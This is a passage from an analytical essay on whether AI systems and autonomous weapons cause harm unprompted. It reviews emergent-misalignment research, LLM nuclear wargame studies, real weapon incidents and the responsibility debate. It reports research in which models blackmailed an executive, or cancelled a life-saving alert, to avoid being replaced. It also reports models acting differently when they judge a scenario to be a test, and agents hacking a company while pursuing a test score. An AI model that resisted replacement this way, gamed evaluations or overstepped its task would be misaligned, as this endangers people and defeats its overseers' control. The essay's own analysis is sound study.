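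The malicious answers count as unprompted under the definitions used for the drone, since nobody had asked for violence in training or in the questions. But the answers are text, and would hurt someone only if a person acted on them. They also do not establish malice, because a model that writes that humans deserve slavery may be imitating a character who thinks so. The pattern that Wang's team found suggests this explanation.

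Betley's team did train the model to deceive its users, as a defender of the slogan can point out, but the deception concerned software, and none of the 6,000 examples contained violence. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, reported that other researchers found the result highly surprising when the team showed it to them in a list of possible outcomes. A language model learns violence from human writing and engineers have to add the restraint, whereas the slogan implies that a machine is harmless until someone adds violence to it. An image recogniser in a guided bomb has not learned from such writing, so it could not go wrong in this way.

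### Blackmail and a cancelled alarm

In June 2025 Anthropic tested whether models would do harm as well as talk about it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at a fictional firm. In most runs, the instructions gave the model a goal, such as advancing American industrial competitiveness. The model could learn from the emails that the firm was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair.

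Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent, although nobody had told the models to threaten anyone. The models behaved safely in a comparison condition where there was no plan to replace the model and its goal did not clash with the firm's. The harm therefore depended on the conflict the researchers had written into the emails.

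In the most extreme scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room with falling oxygen and dangerous heat, and an automatic alert goes out to the emergency services. The model can cancel alerts, a power meant for false alarms. If it cancels this one, the executive will die and be unable to replace it. Most of the models were willing to cancel the alert. This experiment is the closest of the group to the photography drone, because the model's task was clerical and killing the executive removed an obstacle to it. If the scenario had been real, the death would have been unprompted harm.

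Anthropic itself called the set-up extremely contrived. The researchers deliberately removed gentler options, leaving the model only failure or harm. They also placed the important facts close together, as a thriller writer might, and a program that has learned from thousands of thrillers may simply continue the plot.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the percentages as forecasts, because an AI system doing office work would rarely have to choose between being replaced and killing someone. It explains the behaviour itself less well, since in every run the model could have left the alert alone and accepted replacement. One result also fits poorly with the theory that the models were playing along with a story. In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it wrote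 that the situation seemed to be a test.

When the researchers told the models not to jeopardise human safety, blackmail became less common but did not stop. This matters for LeCun's trust in safeguards, because the designers wrote this safeguard in plain English and some models still broke it.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticised this style of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared it with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes, ran too few controls and described the animals in human terms. Anthropic's study did have a control, but the criticism of its language has some merit. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic attributes the harmful acts to "deliberate strategic reasoning". The models did write out reasons before they acted, but the reasons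 a model or a person writes down may not be what caused the act.

Newer models do much better on these tests. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports far less of this behaviour, but the model also remarked unusually often that it seemed to be in a test. When the researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test, some bad behaviour returned. Training has clearly reduced the problem, but it is hard to say by how much when the model can distinguish a test from real work.

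In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, linked the attack mainly to interest in how the test was scored. The attack was harmful without being malicious, but the harm was misdirected rather than unprompted, because the test itself called for hacking.

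### Simulated wars

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In each run, the same model controlled all eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers did not tell the models that they were in a simulation. They ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, including a neutral one in which no attack had taken place.

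In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 chose violent but non-nuclear actions 2 per cent of the time and nuclear attack 0.2 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 chose neither. The researchers scored each day's actions for severity, and GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 over the two weeks. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no reliable pattern that predicted the jumps.

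GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training in following instructions and avoiding harm, chose nuclear attack about 7 per cent of the time, compared with zero for GPT-4. In one run it wrote that many countries have nuclear weapons and added, "We have it! Let's use it." Both versions learned from human writing in much the same way, so the later training appears to account for the difference. In the experiments on faulty code, the restraint also came from later training.

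Nobody ordered an attack in the neutral scenario, so any attack there was unprompted harm, though only in a simulation. But the prompts were not entirely neutral. They cast the model as a military and diplomatic decision-maker and gave the nations conflicting aims, and some nations wanted to overturn the world order. Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study enough runs without such conflicts. All five models are also long out of date.

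In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a similar experiment with much newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a theatre of war, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that the game's accident rule escalated to all-out war. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one.

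News reports on this result ran headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI, as Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie mention in their response to Payne's study, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). Payne's appendices suggest that the game's rules explain part of the result. The rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so a concession could only lose ground, and a side that gained enough territory won. A threat of all-out nuclear attack counted at full strength only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a player that wanted its gravest threats to count fully needed one side or the other to use one first.

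The prompts also encouraged escalation. They warned the leaders that weakness or defeat would bring anything from lost allies to the destruction of the state. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, the prompt stated that "success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". Gemini launched its deliberate all-out attack on the fourth turn of that scenario. The model did roughly what its instructions recommended, so the attack is better classed as ordered harm than as unprompted harm.

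Payne answers the charge that his prompts steered the models by pointing out that all three had the same background material but behaved quite differently, and that each kept its style whichever country it played. This shows that the prompts did not fully determine the models' behaviour, but they may still not have been neutral, since three people can respond differently to the same provocation. His best evidence comes from comparing GPT-5.2's games with and without a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one game out of six, and when it played against itself in a crisis over allies, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with, two of which concerned national survival.

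Other war games of this kind have ended in peace. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a long border dispute. They expected escalation because they had read Rivera and Payne, but over several turns the players staged nuclear demonstrations and avoided war. League and Dawson then decided to raise the stakes, beginning by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Their curiosity was reasonable, but changing peaceful scenarios in this way can leave the literature with more wars than the models would start if left alone.

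The largest study so far used single questions instead of games. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. About half the scenarios were crises in which the model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

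Nuclear use was rare here but almost universal in Payne's games, partly because each of his games contained many chances to use a nuclear weapon. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two choices per turn, which gave about 31 chances per game. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent risk of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one use. Something else must explain the difference between that figure and the 95 per cent in Payne's games, such as the models, the rules or the pressure that builds up over a game.

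Jensen and colleagues also tested how much a prompt's wording can increase escalation. They asked the same questions with and without sentences that described the nation's survival as at stake and a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. With these sentences added, the rate of choosing nuclear threats or nuclear use rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The country a model advised had a larger effect. Averaged over the models, the rate was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States.

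The answers were also unstable. The researchers put each question to each model five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. It is hard to attribute a violent tendency to a machine that changes its advice when asked again. An army might find this instability more worrying than a steady tendency, which it could at least plan around.

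### How human players compare

A figure such as 20 per cent for nuclear threats means little without a comparison to people given the same choice. Neither Payne nor Jensen's team made that comparison. Rivera and colleagues remark that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, and cite research from before language models in which wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use.

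The best direct comparison of people and language models is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues. In the study, 107 national security experts played a wargame with two moves and 21 possible actions, set in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. Language models then played the same game. The experts and models agreed on about half of the actions. They differed systematically on the rest, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

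Payne cites this study as evidence that models are significantly more aggressive than people, but the simulated players' aggression varied with the model used and with whether it wrote out a team discussion before stating the team's actions. The crisis had no nuclear option, so the study doesn't show whether experts would have stopped where Payne's models did not.

Real leaders have fought no nuclear war since 1945, but their record is not a fair comparison for the 95 per cent figure because they face real deaths. People can be quite bloodthirsty in hypothetical wars too. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran. Nearly 60 per cent approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians if it would save the lives of about 20,000 American soldiers. A fair test would compare models with people playing the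 same kind of game, and nobody has yet done this properly for nuclear crises.

### From games to weapons

None of these systems controlled a weapon, and a language model that picks a nuclear attack from a menu only produces text. Most weapons in use run on much narrower software. The language-model results are more relevant to the systems that armies use to analyse intelligence and compare courses of action. Jensen and colleagues worry about those systems because a model that readily suggests nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal to the officials it advises.

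The simulated dogfight trials, however, were a preliminary stage of a DARPA programme that, as Pope and colleagues record, went on to fly full-size aircraft. Aggressive behaviour that is rewarded in a simulator could carry over to an aircraft, just as useful behaviour could, unless someone checks for it first. No reliable check exists for language models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that no current method can verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

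People also chose everything that went into these experiments. Leibo's team put the beam in the game, Betley's team wrote the deceit into the examples, and Anthropic's team wrote the scenario in which the executive was trapped in the server room. In the wide sense of programming, people programmed all of these results. But the systems were given nonviolent tasks, such as picking apples and answering email, so the middle version of the programming claim is false, at least inside a simulation.

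## Reported cases of weapons choosing whom or what to hit

Evidence from war is thinner than evidence from the laboratory, where a researcher can run a language model a hundred times and read all of its output. A missile destroys itself when it works, and the army that fired it decides what outsiders learn. But the evidence from war concerns machines that killed people, or may have done so. For each reported case, it helps to ask what people told the weapon to do, what it selected on its own, whether the harm was ordered, misdirected or unprompted, and who was held accountable.

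### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

Early on 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado bomber that was flying back to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

A Patriot battery is a group of missile launchers with a radar and a control cabin. Its software tracks each object the radar detects, classifies it by speed, height and flight path, and shows the crew a symbol for that class. In an inquiry published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the crew saw what looked like a missile coming straight at them.

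People had written the rules for this class broadly enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought the rules should have been limited to the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's transponder, which was meant to answer coded radio challenges to show that the aircraft was friendly, also did not respond, probably because its power had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily ask headquarters what was in the air.

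The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The Patriot was not strictly acting as an autonomous weapon here, because a person decided to fire. But nearly everything the crew knew about the target came from the system that had misclassified it. A person overseeing a machine can correct its mistakes only if they have another source of information or time to find one.

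Ten days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system was in automatic mode, in which it fires at whatever its software classes as a threat unless someone stops it. Armies want this mode because ballistic missiles arrive so fast that a crew may not have time to approve each shot.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes the event in his book *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado's loss, the unit kept its launchers on standby as a precaution. When the radar showed a false track of a ballistic missile, an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But only the standby setting had kept the automatic mode from firing, so the missiles launched at once. They flew towards the false track and hit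 White's aircraft.

This case comes closest to a machine attacking when its crew thought it would not. It is still misdirected harm, because people had set the system to shoot down missiles and left it in that setting. The officer misunderstood what the order would do, and the software followed its instructions exactly.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in 2005. It criticised the transponder checks for performing poorly and the air defence units for being poorly linked. It also found that the system ran largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. The board judged this arrangement better suited to a heavy missile attack than to the war they were in. During the main fighting, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

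When friendly flights so greatly outnumber missiles, even a good classifier can be dangerous. Suppose the software correctly identified 99.99 per cent of friendly flights, mistaking only one in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights it would raise about four false alarms, against nine real ones. If a crew fired at every warning, nearly a third of its targets would be friendly aircraft.

Both reviews described failures of design, training and equipment, and neither blamed a single person. No one is publicly known to have been tried for either shootdown, although outsiders tend to blame whoever was nearest the controls. The Patriot cases also show that this kind of error can happen without learned software. Three airmen died because rules written by people matched situations those people had not considered.

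### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, during a live-fire exercise at the South African army's training ground at Lohatla, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun swung away from its line of fire and shot into the soldiers beside it, killing nine and wounding more than a dozen. Because this type of gun can track and fire at aircraft under computer control, the technology magazine *Wired* called it a "robot cannon", and the case has appeared in arguments about killer robots ever since.

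An army board of inquiry, whose findings the government announced in early 2008, blamed a mechanical failure. It found that a small pin in the aiming mechanism had sheared, which let the barrels swing while the gun was firing. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air defence guns, had told reporters soon after the accident that he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials in the 1990s. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop it swinging, and the gun knocked the poles down.

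Young's account is good evidence that such guns had swung dangerously before, but weaker evidence about the cause, since either a worn part or a faulty control program can make a gun swing. The board was able to examine the gun itself, but the board belonged to the army whose maintenance and procedures were in question.

The dispute matters less to the slogan than it seems to, because neither explanation involves the gun identifying the soldiers as targets. If the fault was mechanical, the computer played no part in the deaths. If it was in the software, the computer moved the barrels wrongly. The soldiers had loaded the gun and meant it to fire, but it fired in the wrong direction, probably without selecting a target. The case is closer to a lorry's brakes failing than to a drone mistaking a lorry for a rocket launcher. As with the Patriots, no one is publicly known to have faced prosecution.

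### What the UN panel found in Libya

In March 2021 a panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya for the UN Security Council published a report on the civil war there. It said that in 2020 drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating soldiers loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, along with their supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge. The panel wrote that people had programmed the weapons to attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "fire, forget and find".

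The panel used photographs of wreckage to establish that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, and it found that supplying the drone broke the embargo. It did not show that any particular Kargu-2 was flying without an operator when it attacked, and it did not attribute any particular death to one. The drone could have had an autonomous mode without anyone turning it on. Headlines around the world nevertheless announced that a robot had killed a person on its own for the first time, a claim the panel had not made. The manufacturer's chief executive later told the press that the drone could not attack until an operator pressed a button, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

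Five years later, in June 2026, Главком's Ukrainian news report *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* recalled the panel's suggestion and added that nobody had still confirmed a death. If a Kargu-2 did pick out and kill retreating fighters by itself, its users had ordered the harm, because they wanted to hit fighters. The panel faulted only the people who had shipped the weapon, and it faulted them for the shipment.

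### Ten drones near Bakhmut

A clearer claim appeared in a *New Scientist* article by Matthew Sparkes. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a short notice of the article, dates the article to 10 June 2026 and gives its source as "a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry".

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, described a test at a press event held by the Ukrainian embassy. A Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called Terminator mode, in which they searched an area and attacked what they found. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes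 him as saying "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Piloted drones sent to check afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

If the account is accurate, Kokhanovskyy's drones were autonomous weapons by any of the official definitions, and they killed people. People drew a boundary and switched the drones on, and the drones selected whom to hit inside it. This is also a clear case of ordered harm, because the instructions excluded nothing inside the area. The drones could hardly hit a wrong target there, since the order would also have covered a medic, a surrendering soldier or a lost farmer. The account is therefore consistent with the argument in Boots's column.

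The evidence for the attack is one man's recollection. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* ("Without an operator and without a link"), a Ukrainian report from Головне в Україні, says Kokhanovskyy was not there. Главком adds that no footage of the attack exists. Operators of the piloted drones saw bodies and a wrecked truck, but artillery and ordinary drones were killing people every day in that part of the front. It is reasonable to infer that the ten quadcopters caused these deaths, but nobody outside the unit has been able to check. The year is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware puts the test in 2024, two years before the interview, but Kokhanovskyy also said it happened during counter-offensive operations, and Ukraine's main counter-offensive around Bakhmut was in 2023.

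Other writers have made the story sound more definite in repeating it. "A couple of soldiers" became exactly two in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which sensibly adds "if true". The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* attributes the claim to "an official", but Kokhanovskyy is a drone maker. According to Small Wars Journal, he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need a human only at the last step. These interests don't prove that he lied, and he admitted that the test was a one-off and that nobody had put the method into wider use, which someone promoting drones might have left out.

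Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Major Danylo Polozhukho, an officer in a drone regiment that had no part in the test, told *New Scientist* that his unit always keeps an operator involved. It is unclear from published accounts whether the ban was in force at the time of the test, and none mentions an inquiry into the unit that ran it.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

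In the best-documented and most recent case, Russian drones attacked petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia, a large city in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Irtafax's Ukrainian report *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* quotes the head of the regional administration, Ivan Fedorov, as saying that the attacks had been going on since the morning. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) places a fatal strike in the evening, citing the administration's statement that a drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station, killing a young woman and a man and injuring nine people, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

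Neither of these early accounts mentions artificial intelligence. *The New York Times* reported on it seven weeks later, on 24 August, in an investigation based on interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone specialists and the forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage.

In their reconstruction, a Russian crew launched a Molniya, a cheap mass-produced drone that looks like a model aeroplane, and programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station. As it approached, software on board was supposed to find a type of object it had been trained to recognise, most likely a propane tank, and steer into it. But the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

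If the Zaporizhzhia drone chose the final object itself, that would be new. Meduza, a Russian news site in exile, explains in its summary of the *NYT* investigation (2026) that both armies already use machine vision on a large scale, but only to keep a drone locked on a target that an operator has picked. The operator selects a tank on a screen, and the software steers the drone over the last stretch, when jamming often cuts the link. Nobody is thought to have been watching a screen for the Zaporizhzhia drone.

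### What the wreckage can show

It is well established that three civilians died and that the drone was Russian. *New York Times* reporters also saw and photographed the wreckage of two Molniya drones with small Nvidia computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that these were its Jetson Orin modules. But neither was the drone that killed the civilians, and Meduza points out that the wreckage of that drone does not appear in the article. Any account of what it did has to rely partly on its remains, which only the Ukrainian investigators have described, and partly on other drones of the same type.

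There is good evidence that no one was piloting the drone. The investigators found cameras but no antenna for contact with an operator, and Ukrainian air defence detected no radio signals from the group of about six drones it flew in. It could still have been steered without radio, through a long optical fibre that unwinds behind the aircraft, as both armies do with some drones. But no published account mentions a fibre, and the drone carried a computer loaded with pictures of the ground along its route, which a piloted drone would have little use for.

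It is less certain that the software was searching for a target. The evidence for a search is the module's code, which was not encrypted. Investigators say they could read in it the kinds of object the system had been trained to attack. The pictures of the ground are not enough to show a search, because a drone can compare them with its camera's view to correct its course and then dive on a fixed point that somebody marked beforehand, as Boots's cruise missile does, without selecting anything.

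Accounts differ over which drone the module came from. Meduza says it was in the drone that struck the city. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* refers to modules from the attack and from intact test drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* mentions computers in the wreckage of other drones. If the code came only from other drones, the fatal drone's search is inferred from those drones. Even code from the fatal drone would show only what it could do, because a crew can load a function without using it on a given flight.

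The propane tank is a reasonable guess at the drone's target. The drone hit a wall on the way, so the point of impact doesn't show what it was aiming at, and the target has to be inferred from the list of objects in the code and from what is usually found at a petrol station. A record of the computer's detections during the flight could identify the target, but no published account mentions one.

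Almost all of this evidence comes from one side in a war, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target. Still, Ukrainian officials act as if they believe their account. According to Tom's Hardware, the city's defences now include about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, as well as plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. The sheets would do little against a human pilot, who would still recognise the tanks.

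The computer scientist Stuart Russell found the case persuasive. He told the Los Angeles Times that the weapons had no antenna for a pilot but had a powerful computer "with pretrained target categories".

### A fatal miss

Most headlines said that AI had killed three people. That is fair in the causal sense, but the fatal mistake seems to have been a flying error. The drone could have picked out the right tank and still hit the building, and a missile on a fixed course might have struck the same wall. Depending on how the steering worked, the target-recognition system may have had nothing to do with the deaths.

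According to the report, someone sent the drone to destroy part of a petrol station, but it killed three people beside a different building. A successful attack could easily have been worse, because a propane tank exploding at a working petrol station is likely to kill anyone filling up a car, and the crew would have known that. If the crew wanted those people dead, or did not care, the three deaths differ from the plan mainly in where they happened.

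León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer, draws the opposite lesson. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), he asks, "Who intended those deaths?" and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That describes the test near Bakhmut well, but it fits Zaporizhzhia less well because by every account the operators there also selected an address. The software could choose a target only within perhaps a few dozen metres of forecourt. The weapon is still autonomous as the chair of the treaty experts reads the definition, but it is much closer to a cruise missile than to a drone that roams a valley for an hour.

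Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. The Los Angeles Times made the broader claim that these were the first non-combatant deaths from autonomous weapons of any kind, which is true only if land mines are not counted as autonomous weapons.

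The day after the investigation appeared, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross warned that the world was close to a moral red line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Experts told the Los Angeles Times that armies had already crossed it. The Bakhmut test would prove them right if Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate. The newspaper asked the philosopher Ryan Jenkins when the line was crossed, and he chose that test. The Zaporizhzhia case does not prove that armies have crossed the line, because the drone was apparently looking for tanks.

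### The people behind the drone

A defender of the slogan can point to a long list of people without whom the drone would have harmed nobody.

Somebody decided that propane tanks were worth attacking and trained a recogniser to find them, either from scratch or by adapting someone else's. None of the published accounts identifies who did this. Whoever trained it would have known what kind of object the drone would look for, but not necessarily where anyone would send it.

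The launch crew, or a planner who worked with them, loaded the pictures of the route and set the petrol station as the destination. To launch the attack that killed the three people, they did not need to know how the recogniser worked or how often it made mistakes. But they knew that they were sending explosives to a petrol station in a city where people live.

Commanders chose to test the system there. Ukrainian officials say that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Molniya tests followed months of similar trials with another drone, the V2U. Before 6 July, Ukraine had found wreckage with a camera, a computer and no antenna. The commanders therefore knew that the technology was experimental, and they had about two months of flights to learn how it failed. It is unclear how much they learned, because a drone that transmits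 nothing cannot send back images of what it is about to hit.

Nvidia, at the far end of the chain, makes the Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras that students and start-ups can buy from about $249. The company told Tom's Hardware that it does not sell the modules in Russia, did not design them for military use and cannot track them after a sale. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that they are available through resale markets. At least one reseller must have handled the module between the factory and the drone, and The Insider cites American officials who describe China and Hong Kong as the main transit points for restricted technology going to Russia.

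Nvidia contributed a general-purpose module, the Jetson Orin, which could also run a warehouse robot. Ukrainian investigators have now found it in four families of Russian weapons, starting with the V2U in 2025. After the first discovery, Nvidia could no longer claim not to know that its modules might end up in such weapons, even if it had no practical way to prevent it.

Perhaps no single person knew what the drone would look for, where it would go and how well it worked, and no one needed to know who would be standing there. The only official response on record so far is a criminal case that Ukrainian authorities opened on the day of the attacks, for violating the laws and customs of war combined with intentional murder. No suspect has been publicly named, and any legal liability would depend on who knew what.

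### Drone software written with Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had found Russian developers using its Claude model to write software for an autonomous attack drone. The announcement came two months after the strike, which could suggest that this was the same weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, a period that includes the strike.

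The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a planned swarm of FPV drones, small craft that a pilot normally flies using video from an onboard camera. The developers called the project DronDoc or Serafim and started work in mid-May. They were freelancers, and Anthropic judged that they were not part of the Russian state. Their software was meant to coordinate the drones, pick out targets, including people, and set off the explosives without human approval. They had run it on real circuit boards, but Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* reports that it is unclear whether they ever tested it in the field.

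The Molniya is a fixed-wing aircraft already in mass production. Its autonomous test flights began in May, when the freelancers were starting, so they are unlikely to have supplied the software for those flights. Nobody has published evidence connecting the freelancers to the Molniya.

The freelancers' project counts against the narrow version of the programming claim. A trained recogniser already contains rules that nobody wrote, and in this project Claude also wrote and tested much of the ordinary code around it, which we could once assume people had written. The middle version still holds, because the developers asked for a weapon that would find and kill people, and Claude helped them build one.

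### Looking for unprompted harm

In each of these cases, people had loaded a weapon and sent it out or switched it on in order to use force, so none of them shows unprompted harm. Nothing in the public record resembles the photography drone that knocks down a radio mast, or the language model that cancelled an emergency alert while handling email.

This is to be expected from weapons of this kind, because only software that plans would have a reason to attack the mast. As far as anyone outside can tell, the drones over Zaporizhzhia and Bakhmut only matched images and dived. Their users had also given up the power to recall them before take-off by launching them without a receiver, so there was no recall order to resist. The battlefield cases therefore support the middle version of the programming claim for simple weapons, but provide very little evidence about weapons that plan.

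These cases would be more informative if the records were better. To recognise unprompted harm, an investigator needs to know both what people told the machine to do and what its software computed. Armies keep their instructions secret, and a drone that explodes usually destroys the record of its computations. If a reconnaissance drone did fly into a technician, the unit would probably record it as a crash. Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes the related point that after a drone flies through heavy jamming, nobody can verify what it saw or attacked.

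The cases that become public are an unrepresentative sample. The Tornado inquiry took place because the victims belonged to an ally that wanted answers, and the deaths at Lohatla became known because they happened at home in peacetime. A manufacturer volunteered the story of Bakhmut, and the country under attack showed reporters the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia. Motives for speaking or staying silent can bias the record in different directions. A drone maker may exaggerate how independent its product is, while an army whose drone attacked one of its own trucks has little reason to mention it.

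Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told *The New York Times* that Ukraine had tested autonomous drones against fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. According to Digital Trends, he said the tests had killed no civilians. He may be right, but his account comes from one side of the war, and the people best placed to contradict him live under Russian occupation. A fuel store in Crimea may also have workers nearby, just as a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia has customers.

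Nobody outside the armies knows how many autonomous flights there have been. Three deaths in ten flights would be a far higher rate than three in ten thousand, so it is impossible to tell from these cases whether such drones kill civilians more or less often than piloted ones do.

| Case | What people specified | What the machine selected | Class of harm | Who was held to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
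| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Broad written criteria for hostile missiles; the crew fired | The label "anti-radiation missile" for a friendly aircraft | Misdirected | No known prosecution |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic fire at ballistic missiles | A false missile track | Misdirected | No known prosecution |
| Gun at Lohatla, 2007 | Live fire in an exercise | Probably nothing | Misdirected | No known prosecution; the army blamed a broken part |
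| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Reportedly, attack without a data link | Unknown | Ordered, if it hit fighters | Its suppliers, for breaking the embargo |
| Test near Bakhmut, 2023 or 2024 | Destroy whatever is in an area | Reportedly a couple of soldiers and a truck | Ordered | No one |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | One petrol station and, reportedly, types of object to hit | Probably a propane tank, which it missed | Misdirected | No named suspect; Ukraine opened a war-crimes case |

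## Whether the people behind the weapon can be blamed

Armies often fail to punish people who plainly deserve it, so the lack of known convictions for these battlefield deaths doesn't by itself establish a responsibility gap, meaning deaths for which nobody deserves the blame. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether autonomous weapons could create such a gap.

### Machines that outgrow their manuals

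An ordinary machine's operating manual helps people decide who is to blame when someone is hurt. If a crane works as its manual describes and the driver drops a beam on someone, the driver is responsible. If the brake fails in a way the manual doesn't cover, the driver has an excuse, and people hold the manufacturer responsible.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that the manufacturer and operator of a learning machine cannot fairly bear moral responsibility or legal liability for what it does. The machine changes its behaviour with experience, so they cannot, even in principle, predict its actions. Society could either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody can be held responsible for some of the harm they cause under traditional ideas of responsibility.

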